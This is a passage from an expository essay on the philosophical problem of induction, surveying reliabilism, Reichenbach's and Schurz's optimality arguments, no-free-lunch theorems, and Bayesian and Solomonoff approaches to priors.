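The American philosopher Ernest Sosa took up Stroud's complaint. He distinguishes two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable ability. A child who recognises her mother's voice has it, as does a dog that knows where its food is. Reflective knowledge also requires some understanding of where the belief comes from and why that source is reliable. Sosa thinks we can reach reflective knowledge by using perception, memory and reasoning to build a coherent picture of ourselves and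 our abilities. This picture supports the abilities that produced it, which is circular, but he sees no other way for any thinker to understand their own knowledge in full generality. In his view, Stroud is complaining that we lack something nobody could have.

That reply is strong, because a complaint about our position is less troubling if it applies to every possible position. Sosa also argues that people who build an equally coherent picture around a crystal ball lack reflective knowledge, because such knowledge requires reliable abilities as well as coherence, and crystal balls are unreliable. But the crystal-gazers can say the same of us. Sosa has explained what we would have to be like to know that induction is reliable, but he hasn't given us a neutral way to check that we are like that. Stroud wanted such a check, and Sosa thinks it unreasonable to want one.

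### The clairvoyant and the victim of deception

Other critics deny that justification consists in reliability. In 1980 BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is perfectly reliable about certain matters but has no evidence for or against the claim that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance produces a true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it was irrational of Norman to hold this belief, because from Norman's own point of view it was an accident that it was true.

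Goldman's theory may already deal with this case, because it also requires that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give the belief up. Norman could have reflected that convictions with no apparent source are usually mistaken. Sosa can say that Norman has animal knowledge at best.

Papineau gives less weight to judgements about invented cases, since some support reliabilism and others its rivals. He prefers to ask what we need in order to avoid error. This approach doesn't clearly help him with Norman's case, because someone trying to avoid error has to choose which sources to trust, and Norman has no basis for trusting his clairvoyance.

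The case matters for induction because someone who has read Hume may seem to be in Norman's position, using a method that works without any reason to think it does. Van Cleve can answer that her record of successful inductions is a reason. Norman would be justified too if he had written down his hunches and compared them with the newspapers. But the newspapers are independent of his clairvoyance, while the reader of Hume has to use induction to conclude anything about tomorrow from her record. BonJour would not accept that this gives her an independent reason.

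The opposite difficulty is that people can seem justified even though their methods are unreliable. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen described such a case in 1983. Suppose a demon gives a man exactly the experiences you are having, though nothing he seems to see exists. He weighs his evidence as carefully as you do and draws the same conclusions. Nearly all of them are false, yet he seems as reasonable as you, and more reasonable than another victim who believes whatever he hopes is true.

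Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification and allowed that the victim has the weaker kind, that of holding a belief blamelessly. Alston likewise accepts that people can do their best by their own standards and still form beliefs unreliably. But the careful victim reasons better than the hopeful one, who may be just as blameless if he can't help his wishful thinking.

Sosa suggested judging the victim's methods by how reliable they are in *our* world. The careful victim then counts as reasoning well, since careful reasoning works here. But we can give him credit on this basis only if induction works in our world, which is what Hume doubted.

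The two victims show a conflict between things we want from justification. If justification depends on how well people reason from what is available to them, the careful victim is as justified as we are, and being justified is no sign that our predictions will come true. If it depends on reliability, it is connected with truth, unlike Strawson's standards for being "reasonable", but we may be unable to tell whether we have it.

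### Why our logic should be reliable at all

Even if reliability is enough to justify our use of modus ponens, it may seem remarkably lucky that we use a reliable rule. Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, separates two questions. The first is how our deductive reasoning works, such that it is reliable. Schechter thinks this is easy to answer, because we follow rules such as modus ponens, which can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The second is how we came to have reliable rules instead of some of the many unreliable ones.

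He borrows an example from the American philosopher Hartry Field. Suppose a stranger claims to have mostly true beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal. If we had good reason to think that nothing could explain such accuracy, we would doubt the claim. Our accuracy about logic is puzzling too, since logical facts don't affect our eyes and ears and don't seem to depend on what we think.

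It wouldn't be enough to find out what causes us to use modus ponens and add that the rule is valid. Suppose the number of people who rode the New York subway was prime every day in March. We might explain why each passenger rode on the days they did. Those facts would entail that the totals were prime, but the run of primes would still look like a coincidence. Similarly, a history of how we came to use modus ponens might leave it a coincidence that the rule we use is reliable.

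Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, suggests that natural selection could remove the coincidence. An animal that knows a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it isn't in the first, will do better if it concludes that the predator is in the second. Schechter argues that deduction is useful because it puts information into a form we can act on, even though the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information that wasn't already in the premises. If you know that a glass of water is either here or over there, and that it isn't here, you won't start walking until you conclude that it is over there.

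One worry is that selection would have rewarded our ancestors only for reasoning well about subjects such as food and danger, but modus ponens works just as well in geometry. Schechter thinks that its wider reliability is a by-product. A rule that preserved truth only in reasoning about predators would need extra conditions, so the general rule is simpler and takes a brain less effort to use.

The American philosopher Stephen Stich objected that evolution can favour useful errors. An animal that often runs from harmless noises may outlive one that sometimes ignores a lion. Schechter accepts this but thinks it matters less for deduction, which is slow and works on any subject. These features suit it to long-term planning, where mistakes do serious harm and there is time to avoid them. He admits that his account explains why reliable reasoning is common in the population but not why a particular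 person has it, since that depends on what she inherited and on chance mutations in her ancestors.

Schechter assumes that standard logic is at least roughly correct, and the story about the groves depends on the animal's inference being a good one. His answer would therefore be circular as a proof that our logical rules are valid, but he is trying to resolve a tension among things we already believe, namely that logic doesn't depend on us, that we are good at it, and that the scientific account of us is correct. Scientists can use their eyes to discover how eyes work, and we can likewise use logic to explain how people came to reason well.

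Some philosophers think that evolution should make us doubt our abilities instead. Alvin Plantinga argues in *Evolution versus Naturalism* that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism has a reason to distrust all their faculties, including those that led them to accept evolution. By naturalism he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. His argument requires that evolution without God would be unlikely to give us reliable faculties. Schechter's account gives us a reason to deny this in the case of deduction, but we have to use deduction to understand that reason.

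We can learn less from natural selection about induction than about deduction. An ancestor who expected every pattern to stop at midnight tonight would have behaved exactly like one who expected the patterns to continue, and would have left as many descendants. The habit of expecting patterns to continue indefinitely may have spread because, like unrestricted deduction, it is simpler for a brain to carry out. But unrestricted modus ponens can never lead from truth to falsehood, whereas this inductive habit could begin to fail tomorrow.

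## The view that induction is the best available method

Reliabilists leave it open whether induction will go on working tomorrow. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought we can defend using it without knowing whether it will. In the 1930s he accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but argued that it will succeed if any method will. He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a gravely ill patient, but knows that nothing else can. The doctor has a good reason to operate, though this doesn't show that the patient is likely to live.

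### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limits of frequencies. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* illustrates this with death caps, which are poisonous mushrooms. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 people to eat one have died, so the frequency of deaths so far is 0.8. This frequency will change as more people eat death caps. It has a limit if it settles around some value, so that for any margin, however small, the frequency eventually stays within that margin of the value. Reichenbach called the world uniform if frequencies have limits. His inductive method, which philosophers now call the straight rule, is to assume that the limit is close to the frequency observed so far and to update this estimate with each new case.

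If there is a limit, anyone who keeps using the straight rule will eventually get as close to it as we like. This follows from the definition of a limit, so we can prove it without assuming anything about the world. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Salmon put the argument in a table, which Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, reproduces:

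| | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| We use induction | Success | Failure |
| We use another method | Success or failure | Failure |

In neither column does another method do better than induction, and in the first it may do worse.

The guarantee covers only the long run, and infinitely many other rules have it too. One of them is to use the straight rule only after a million people have eaten death caps, and until then to predict that nobody who eats one will die. Briesen replies that such rules succeed only because they end up agreeing with the straight rule, which is simpler. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to eat a mushroom.

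The table also leaves out the option of making no predictions. If nature is not uniform, a person who suspends judgement avoids the false beliefs that induction would give her. Briesen thinks the only answer is that we have to make predictions to survive. This is a small concession, since nobody can live without them.

The worst problem is that the bottom right cell is wrong, because a method can succeed even where frequencies have no limit. Suppose a series has one death, then two survivals, four deaths, eight survivals and so on, doubling each time. The frequency of deaths swings between about one third and two thirds for ever, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every case. Even if there were no pattern, a clairvoyant could do the same.

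Reichenbach replied that if a clairvoyant kept being right, her rate of success would be a frequency with a limit, so people who use induction could discover it and rely on her. But he never explained how this helps to defend using induction on mushrooms. Someone who learns by induction that the clairvoyant is reliable has a reason to ask her about mushrooms instead of using induction. Briesen thinks the straight rule can still provide this defence if we apply it to methods as well as to events. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed a different repair that relies on results from machine learning.

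### Prediction games

Schurz separates object-induction, which we apply to events, from meta-induction, which we apply to methods of predicting events. He claims for meta-induction what Reichenbach claimed for the straight rule.

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, describes a game in which, each round, every player predicts the value of the next event on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, 1 can stand for rain and 0 for a dry day, so a prediction of 0.8 is a fairly confident forecast of rain. The players are a finite pool of methods, such as a meteorologist's model, an astrologer's chart and the rule of expecting yesterday's weather again. The pool can include any method whose predictions and past record are available to us, even if we have no idea how it works.

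A player's loss on each prediction is the distance between the prediction and the event, and the score is 1 minus the loss. So a forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. A method's success rate is its average score so far. Schurz allows other ways of measuring loss, as long as the loss from an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their separate losses.

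One more player, the meta-inductivist, sees the other players' predictions and records before she makes her own prediction, which is a weighted average of theirs. In the simplest version, a method's weight is the amount by which its success so far exceeds hers, or zero if it has done no better. In the version with the best guarantee, a method's weight is e^(ηS), where S is the method's total score and η controls how strongly she reacts to differences in score. The value of η is √(8 ln m / (n + 1)), where m is the number of methods and n is the number of rounds so far. Subtracting her own total from every S would not change any method's share of the weight, so this version also depends on how far each method is ahead of or behind her.

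Schurz's theorem has two parts, and it holds for every possible sequence of events and every finite pool:

- In the long run, the gap between her success rate and that of the best method in the pool shrinks to nothing.
- After n rounds, her success rate is below that of the best method by at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n).

With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, ln m is about 2.30. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.048, so the shortfall is at most 0.085. If the best method has a success rate of 0.90, hers is at least 0.815. The guarantee is weak at first and improves slowly:

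| Methods in the pool | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 0.147 | 0.0147 |

This can be proved without assumptions about the world. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* gives a short proof for a related game. Suppose that ten methods predict by stating probabilities, and we score each by the probability it gave to the whole sequence of events that actually happened. The meta-inductivist starts with equal confidence in each method and updates on their records, so that the probability she gives any sequence is the average of the ten methods' probabilities for it. The average of ten non-negative numbers is at least a tenth of the largest, so whatever happens, she gives the actual sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the best method gave it. Spread over 1,000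 rounds, a factor of ten is about a quarter of one per cent per round.

The theorem compares methods on each sequence separately, so it needs no assumption about which sequences are probable. Schurz and the computer scientist David Wolpert disagree about how this result fits with the proof that all methods do equally well on average.

### Why she shouldn't copy the leader

It would be simpler to copy whichever method has the best record. Sterkenburg explains how badly this can go. Suppose that one method always predicts rain and another never does. A copier follows the leader and, when they are tied, predicts rain. Now suppose that dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one:

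| Day | Leader so far | Copier predicts | Weather | Meta-inductivist's forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tie | Rain | Dry | 0.50 |
| 2 | "Never rain" | Dry | Rain | 0.16 |
| 3 | Tie | Rain | Dry | 0.50 |
| 4 | "Never rain" | Dry | Rain | 0.24 |

Each method is right half the time, but the copier is wrong every day. The meta-inductivist, who uses the weights given above, also starts badly, with a success rate of 35 per cent after four days. But she reacts less and less to a lead of one day, and after 1,000 days her success rate is about 48 per cent, where the theorem guarantees at least 45 per cent.

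The meta-inductivist does better because she can hedge. If she had to say "rain" or "dry", she could be wrong every day, whatever rule she used. For games that forbid hedging, Schurz imagines a group of meta-inductivists who divide their predictions to match the weights, so that if the weight for rain is 0.6, six out of ten predict rain. The group's average success is then close to optimal. But each member still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the guarantee doesn't cover any particular member.

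### From meta-induction to object-induction

So far nothing favours meteorology over astrology. In a world where astrologers were always right, the meta-inductivist would soon be following them. Schurz therefore adds an empirical step:

1. Whatever happens, someone who weights the available methods by their success will in the long run do as well as the best of them.
2. So it is reasonable to weight methods by their success so far.
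3. So far, object-inductive methods have been more successful than the non-inductive methods available to us.
4. So it is reasonable to favour object-inductive methods now.

Line 3 is also the premise of Black's and Van Cleve's inductive defences, but they used induction to infer its future success from its past success. Schurz relies instead on line 2, which he supports with a theorem, so he denies that the argument is circular. A counter-inductivist, who gives more weight to methods the more they have failed, has no such theorem to support her. If her pool contained a method that was always right and one that was always wrong, she would follow the wrong one for ever.

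The argument doesn't show that induction will succeed. If nature becomes chaotic tomorrow, every method in the pool may fail, in which case meta-induction will fail too. Schurz accepts this because he thinks a method is reasonable to use if it is the best one available, even if it may fail. *Review of Gerhard Schurz Optimality Justifications* (Pettigrew 2024) notes that Schurz, as an internalist, wants a justification that people can find persuasive by reflecting on it. A reliabilist can say only that induction justifies our beliefs if it is reliable, whereas anyone who follows Schurz's proof can see why meta-induction is optimal.

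It is harder to justify believing a method's predictions than to justify using it. The sailor who had only a child's map had good reason to steer by it, but none to think it accurate. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts that if the best method is only slightly better than guessing, we should use it without believing what it predicts. But he thinks we can justify belief when methods predict probabilities. He argues that we have to act, and that our actions reveal how probable we take things to be. It would be incoherent to act as if rain were 70 per cent likely while believing something else, so we should adopt the best method's probabilities as our own. This works if acting on a probability commits us to believing it. The sailor could deny that it does, and say that he is steering by the map only because he has nothing better.

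### How much weight induction has earned

Sterkenburg accepts much of Schurz's argument but thinks line 3 is too weak to support line 4. A method can have the highest weight in the pool without having most of the weight. If object-induction has 10 per cent and ninety rivals have 1 per cent each, and the rivals all disagree with it, the meta-inductivist's prediction will be close to theirs. To justify following object-induction, we need to know that it has been so much more successful than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight.

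Schurz's formula gives the lead that object-induction needs to receive most of the weight. Suppose there are ten methods and 1,000 rounds. If object-induction has a success rate of 0.80 and each of its nine rivals has 0.79, it gets only about 30 per cent of the weight. If the rivals each have 0.75, it gets 99 per cent. So a modest lead is enough if the record is long. Science surely has such a lead over horoscopes in predicting eclipses, but it is less clear that it has one in predicting share prices.

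Henderson objects that even a large lead would not transfer the justification from one method to the other. The transfer seems to depend on the principle that if we are justified in using one method in a situation, we are also justified in using any other method that gives nearly the same prediction there. This principle is false, because a coin toss may happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning, and that doesn't justify us in tossing coins. In a short reply, *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) agrees that the principle is implausible and says that he needs only a much weaker one.

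The coin is a poor comparison in one respect. It matches science only by luck, whereas the meta-inductivist agrees with object-induction because she has looked at its record and given it most of the weight. But Henderson is right that this makes meta-induction the justified method, and that object-induction is only the method it currently leads her to use. The argument gives no support to someone who has always used object-induction and has never compared its record with that of any other method.

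Sterkenburg also concludes that Schurz can justify sticking with object-induction only for now, because another method may later do better and the meta-inductivist will then switch to it. Schurz replies that every scientific theory is in the same position, since new evidence can always overturn it. He takes more seriously the related objection that his argument covers only the next event, whereas scientists believe generalisations.

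To answer it, Schurz considers forecasts that do not depend on the order of past cases. Suppose you have seen two black birds and then a white one. If you would give the next bird the same probability of being black had the white one come first, statisticians call your probabilities exchangeable. In effect, you are treating the birds as a sample from a population with a fixed proportion of black birds. Schurz proposes playing many games about the same kind of event, with the cases in different orders and with forecasts of both the next case and the distant future. The competing methods must include some that would do well if the proportions changed over time. If the meta-inductivist's forecasts still come out roughly exchangeable, he thinks we are justified in believing the generalisation. We needn't wait for distant events, because we can test the methods on past events, such as ice ages,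 that nobody used in designing them.

This is an improvement, but the guarantee is weakest for long-range forecasts. Ice ages occur roughly every 100,000 years, so a million years of records gives only ten rounds. With ten methods, the shortfall after ten rounds can be as large as 0.85. Schurz also limits his conclusion to periods over which we can test predictions. He thinks meta-induction can support "all ravens are black" for the foreseeable future, but not the claim that salt will always dissolve in water. For that he needs inference to the best explanation, which he says is harder to justify than induction.

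### Which methods belong in the pool

The meta-inductivist does nearly as well as the best method in her pool, but the pool contains only the methods she has access to, and people keep inventing new ones. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can cope with an expanding pool. Schurz responded in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending his theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided that the number of methods grows less than exponentially. The formula for a fixed pool suggests why this condition is needed. If the number of methods doubled every round, ln m would grow as fast as n, and the bound would never shrink. If ten methods were added every round, there would be 10,000 after 1,000 rounds, and the formula would give a shortfall of at most 0.17. The condition is easy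 to accept because nobody could keep records on an exponentially growing pool.

Bakshi accepts the theorem but disputes the empirical step. To check the track record of object-induction, we have to know which methods count as object-inductive, which Bakshi calls the identification problem. Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested using Norton's material theory, on which local facts determine which inductions are good. But Bakshi points out that Norton's theory ignores track records. Norton would say that a fact about crystals justified Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride, but that inference had no record of success for a meta-inductivist to check.

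Sterkenburg's simpler answer is that we needn't define induction. Most people agree that there is something like a scientific method, that it differs from consulting horoscopes, and that it has predicted better. This is enough to answer an astrologer, but not someone who expects the laws of nature to change at midnight tonight, because that person's method shares every past success of science.

Meta-induction gives no way to choose between methods with the same record, which Bakshi calls the indetermination problem. Suppose a pool contains only object-induction and a midnight method, and both have predicted every sunrise for 1,000 days. For tomorrow, object-induction predicts a sunrise and the midnight method predicts none. Because their records are equal, they get equal weight, and the meta-inductivist's forecast of a sunrise is 0.5. After the sun rises, the midnight method still has 48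 per cent of the weight, and its share takes about two months of sunrises to fall to 1 per cent.

Tomoji Shogenji suggested to Schurz that the large number of midnight methods might solve the problem. If we admit one, we should admit them all, including those that switch next week or next century. Nearly all of them agree with object-induction about tomorrow, so its prediction gets most of the weight. Schurz replies that this works only for methods that switch once. If we also admit methods that switch back and forth any number of times, then for yes-or-no events exactly half of them disagree with object-induction about tomorrow. Shogenji also proposed penalising the midnight method for having an adjustable feature, the time of the switch, as statisticians penalise curves adjusted to fit the data. Schurz answers that nobody has adjusted the switch time to fit the data, because any future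 time fits equally well.

Schurz has two replies. First, he compares object-induction only with methods that people have actually used, such as astrology and divination, and nobody uses midnight methods. Second, he has proved that the meta-inductivist can do as well in the long run as the best method that switches between the methods in her pool, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. She needs to keep records only on the methods in the pool. So if the world changes at midnight and her pool contains a method suited to the new conditions, she will eventually catch up with someone who predicted the change. But this gives her no reason today to expect that the change won't happen.

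In his 2019 book, Schurz also used simplicity to decide which methods to admit, and excluded midnight methods because they take longer to describe. Bakshi objects that this amounts to assuming that they won't be right, which is an inductive assumption. That is a little unfair, since Schurz claims only that the meta-inductivist does as well as the methods in her pool, and this claim doesn't require assuming that the excluded ones will fail. But the theorem is equally true of a pool that includes midnight methods, and her forecast of tomorrow's sunrise may be close to 1 without them and 0.5 with them. Anyone who thinks the first forecast is the reasonable one needs a reason to exclude them, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

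### Disputes about the past

Schurz also assumes that people can agree on the record of how well different methods have predicted. J. Brian Pitts objected that they often don't. More than half the world's population belongs to a religion whose traditions include prophecy or miracles, and many believers think that prophets have been right. The Stoics defended both divination and science by their past successes. If a believer counts such successes, meta-induction may lead her to a method that is only partly inductive.

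Schurz agrees that meta-induction could in principle favour prophecy, but thinks the evidence for prophecy's success is bad. He says that reports of miracles rest on hearsay, imagination or wishful thinking. He would admit only observations that anyone could learn to make by being shown examples, whatever their theories or religion. This standard is fair to both sides when they are looking at the same thing, but it helps less with an ancient report, because nobody can now check what the witness saw. Hume advised asking whether the miracle or a mistake by the witness would be more surprising, but we judge that by experience of how the world and witnesses usually behave. If we use induction in this way to decide which prophecies came true, we are relying on it to establish the track record that is supposed to support induction.

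The two sides could instead start a new record, in which a prophet and a meteorologist each write down forecasts for the next thousand days and everyone watches the results. Both sides would then reach the same conclusion by meta-induction, though they could not have used it to decide whom to trust on the first day.

### An optimality argument for logic

Even if all these objections fail, Schurz's defence of induction still depends on the logic used in its proof. He rejects rule-circular defences of logic because such arguments can support incompatible conclusions. In *Optimality Justifications* (2024) he tries to justify deduction in the same way as induction. According to Pettigrew, the book builds a foundationalist theory in which the basic beliefs are some of our beliefs about our own minds and some truths that depend only on meaning. We derive all our other justified beliefs from these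 by classical logic, induction and inference to the best explanation, and Schurz argues that each of these methods is optimal.

Classical logic is the standard logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. Some logicians prefer other systems, such as one in which sentences can also be undecided. Schurz has argued that classical logic is optimal because we can translate the main rival systems into it without losing anything. For example, in one three-valued logic "it will rain or it won't" need not be true, since it may be undecided whether it will rain. A classical logician can add expressions such as "it is settled that" and agree that "it is settled that it will rain or settled that it won't" need not be true. She can then understand everything her rival says and accept his inferences in translation. So someone who chooses classical logic loses nothing, just as a meta-inductivist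 loses nothing in the long run by not choosing astrology.

The comparison is imperfect because logic has no score that corresponds to the success of a prediction. The argument shows that classical logic can express what its rivals express, which gives logicians who disagree a reason to use it as a common language. But to show that the translations are correct, Schurz has to reason from the definitions of the two systems, using rules such as modus ponens. He can answer that defenders of the rival logics accept this reasoning too, since most of them reason classically about simple tables of truth-values. That makes it a good argument to give them, but it does not help someone who wonders whether anyone is entitled to use modus ponens.

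## Whether probability theory can justify induction

Schurz's theorem about meta-induction makes no assumptions about which sequences of events are probable. An older approach starts from such assumptions and tries to prove that, given our experience, the next loaf of bread will very probably nourish us.

The usual method is Bayesian updating. You start with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. When new evidence arrives, you multiply each prior by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives your new probabilities.

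### Two forecasters and one machine

Suppose that a new machine has worked in all ten of its trials, and two people want to know how likely it is to work next time. Before the trials, Ruth treated every long-run success rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that someone who starts this way should give the next success a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, so Ruth's answer is 11/12.

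Simon began by treating every *sequence* of successes and failures as equally probable. Like the gambler at Barnett and Li's roulette wheel, he can learn nothing from the record. He therefore gives the next trial a 1/2 chance of success, and would still do so after a million successes.

We can see where they differ by looking at their priors for just two trials:

| Sequence | Ruth's prior | Simon's prior |
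|---|---|---|
| success, success | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| success, failure | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| failure, success | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| failure, failure | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If the first trial succeeds, Ruth thinks a second success is twice as probable as a failure, because her prior already favoured sequences whose outcomes are alike.

Ruth and Simon can both appeal to the principle of indifference, which White used in his defence of induction. Ruth treats all success rates as equally likely, while Simon treats all sequences as equally likely. As Henderson notes, the principle gives conflicting answers when we divide up the possibilities in different ways. Huemer has suggested applying it to whichever possibilities are most basic in explaining the others. That favours Ruth if a stable tendency in the machine explains its results, but we wanted to find out whether it has one.

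Simon's prior is also less modest than it looks, because his probabilities are the same as those of someone certain he is watching a fair coin. Other priors lead to counter-induction. If you are sure that a pack contains ten red cards and ten black ones, and you have drawn all ten reds, you should be certain that the next card is black. Someone who thought of the machine's successes this way would expect it to fail next, and would be updating as correctly as Ruth.

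### No free lunch

In the 1990s Wolpert proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems, a set of general results like Simon's. They show that if we score each prediction as right or wrong, all methods of predicting unseen cases from seen ones have the same error rate, averaged over every possible way the unseen cases could turn out. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, explains what he takes the theorems to mean for Schurz.

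For example, suppose a forecaster has recorded the weather for ten days and must predict whether each of the next two will be wet or dry. There are four possible outcomes. Whatever she predicts, she will get both days right in one of them, exactly one day right in two of them, and neither day right in the last. So a method that beats another in some possible worlds must do correspondingly worse in the rest.

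Wolpert uses these results to argue for limits on what meta-induction can achieve. The theorems compare methods one at a time, whereas a meta-inductivist watches other methods and adjusts to them, which guarantees that she never falls far behind the best. Wolpert accepts this guarantee but thinks it does little to justify the induction scientists use, since they compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them. He also imagines a rival who follows the methods with the worst records. For every prior on which the meta-inductivist does well, there is another on which the rival does equally well.

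Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the theorems rest on a prior biased against induction. Averaging over all sequences with equal weight amounts to treating them as equally probable, as Simon does. This prior gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods. Schurz thinks nobody should dismiss these sequences in advance, because there are infinitely many of them and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance. He adds that if the meta-inductivist can see the rival's predictions, she will end up following the rival wherever the rival does best.

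Wolpert had anticipated part of this reply. He called Schurz "simply wrong" to say that the theorems treat the uniform prior as special, arguing that they only count possibilities and don't assume that these are equally probable. In another version of the theorem, he averages over all priors instead of all sequences, and the methods still perform equally well on average. Schurz answers that this is the uniform prior again, one level up. He illustrates this poorly, by imagining that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally probable, which is Ruth's prior and allows her to learn. But his conclusion is correct, because an average over all priors on whole sequences favours no sequence and so gives each one the same probability.

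Wolpert can prove his theorems without believing that all sequences are equally probable, but anyone who concludes from them that induction is no more likely to succeed than guessing has to believe that, or something close to it. Wolpert is still right that rejecting the uniform prior doesn't by itself favour induction, since the person who compares the machine to a pack of cards rejects it too. Although Schurz's guarantee holds on every sequence, it is of little use if Simon is right, because then every method in the pool will almost certainly succeed about half the time.

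### Most samples resemble their populations

The American philosopher Donald Williams tried in 1947 to avoid the choice of a prior altogether, and the Australian philosopher David Stove developed his argument in the 1980s. Applied to ravens, it runs:

1. Most large samples closely resemble the populations they come from.
2. The ravens that people have observed are a large sample of ravens.
3. So, probably, they closely resemble the whole population of ravens.
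4. Nearly all the observed ravens are black.
5. So, probably, nearly all ravens are black.

Line 1 is a mathematical truth. Whatever proportion of a population is black, at least 94 per cent of samples of 1,000 will match that proportion to within three percentage points. To reach line 3, Williams used the kind of inference we use when we conclude that a rabbit is probably white because 90 per cent of rabbits are white.

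Several critics have said that Williams's argument works only for random samples. According to Henderson, its defenders reply that it is enough to have no reason to think our sample is unrepresentative. But we know our sample is unusual because it includes no ravens that have yet to hatch. If there will be many such ravens, nearly all large samples of past and future ravens would include some. Williams's defenders can say that this doesn't make our sample unrepresentative, but Hume's question was whether the past represents the future.

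The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking found a subtler fault in the argument. A way of guessing can be right most of the time without being credible every time we use it. Suppose there are 1,000 urns, of which 999 contain 50 per cent black balls and one contains 55 per cent. We pick an urn at random and draw 1,000 balls, putting each one back. If we always guess that the sample is within three points of the urn's true proportion, we will be right about 95 per cent of the time. Now suppose that our sample has 550 black balls. A half-black urn rarely produces such a sample, but there are so many of these urns that the chance we have one is still 87 per cent. Our guess is therefore probably wrong for this sample.

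To work that out, we had to know how common each kind of urn was, so we needed a prior. Simon can also accept line 1. On his prior, most samples of a long sequence resemble the whole, because both are nearly always about half successes. When he sees ten successes in a row, he concludes that he has an unusual sample. So the argument works only if a striking sample is more likely to come from a striking population than to be a fluke.

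### How evidence outweighs priors

Bayesians who admit that they need priors often add that the choice hardly matters, because enough evidence will bring people with different priors into agreement. Colin Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) examines this idea and sets out a theorem that seems to refute Hume. If you give any probability above zero to the hypothesis that a machine always works, your probability that it will work next time must approach 1 as it keeps working.

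This is because a machine that always works will work the first n times, so you must think n successes in a row at least as probable as "it always works". Your probability for the whole run is the product of your probabilities for each success, given the ones before it. If you gave "it always works" a probability of 1/1,000, you can give the next success a probability of 1/2 or less, and then see it happen, at most nine times, because ten such successes would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or less.

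The theorem does not determine when those nine occasions come. A woman might be 1 per cent sure that the sun will always rise and 99 per cent sure that it will rise for exactly 10,000 days. After 10,000 sunrises she is still 99 per cent sure that there won't be another, because both hypotheses predicted everything she has seen. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the general point that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities, a result Popper called "shattering".

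People who disagree only about a success rate face a milder version of the problem. Laplace's rule belongs to a family of rules that give the next success a probability of (s + k)/(n + 2k), where a larger k means slower learning. Ruth's k is 1, and Simon's answer is the limit as k grows:

| Successes in a row | k = 1 (Ruth) | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Simon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
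| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.524 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.5 |

Everyone except Simon eventually agrees with Ruth, but no single number of successes is enough for every value of k. All these forecasters treat the trials as exchangeable, meaning the order of the results doesn't matter to them. Henderson describes this as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. The woman who expects the last sunrise on day 10,000 does not make this assumption.

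Howson explains why we can't avoid bias by giving every hypothesis a probability above zero. At most two incompatible hypotheses can have a probability of at least 1/2, at most three can have at least 1/3, and so on, so we could put all the hypotheses with a probability above zero in a numbered list. But mathematicians have proved that no numbered list can include every infinite sequence of successes and failures. Almost all the sequences must therefore get a probability of zero, and we make the inductive assumption when we choose which ones get more.

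Even Ruth gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the machine will work for ever. In the 1930s the British scientist Harold Jeffreys dealt with this by giving half of the prior probability to that hypothesis and spreading the rest evenly over the possible success rates. After ten successes, the hypothesis has a probability of 11/12. Costa (2025) objects in *From Hume to Jaynes* that Jeffreys's choice of prior is arbitrary and cannot come from the data, so it only moves Hume's problem elsewhere.

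### Preferring simple hypotheses

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a less arbitrary way to choose priors. He treated hypotheses as computer programs that generate predictions, and gave shorter programs higher priors. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, and every extra digit halves its prior. A program for "the sun rises every day" can be short, while one for "the sun rises every day until midnight tonight" also has to specify the date. If that takes 20 more digits, its prior is about a million times smaller. Since both hypotheses imply every sunrise so far, the ratio stays at about a million to one, and Solomonoff's method gives a high probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

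Bayesians can prove that Solomonoff's method will learn any pattern that a computer could generate. If a Bayesian forecaster's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her predictions will almost certainly converge on that hypothesis's predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff has essentially solved the problem of induction. They compare his prior to the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics.

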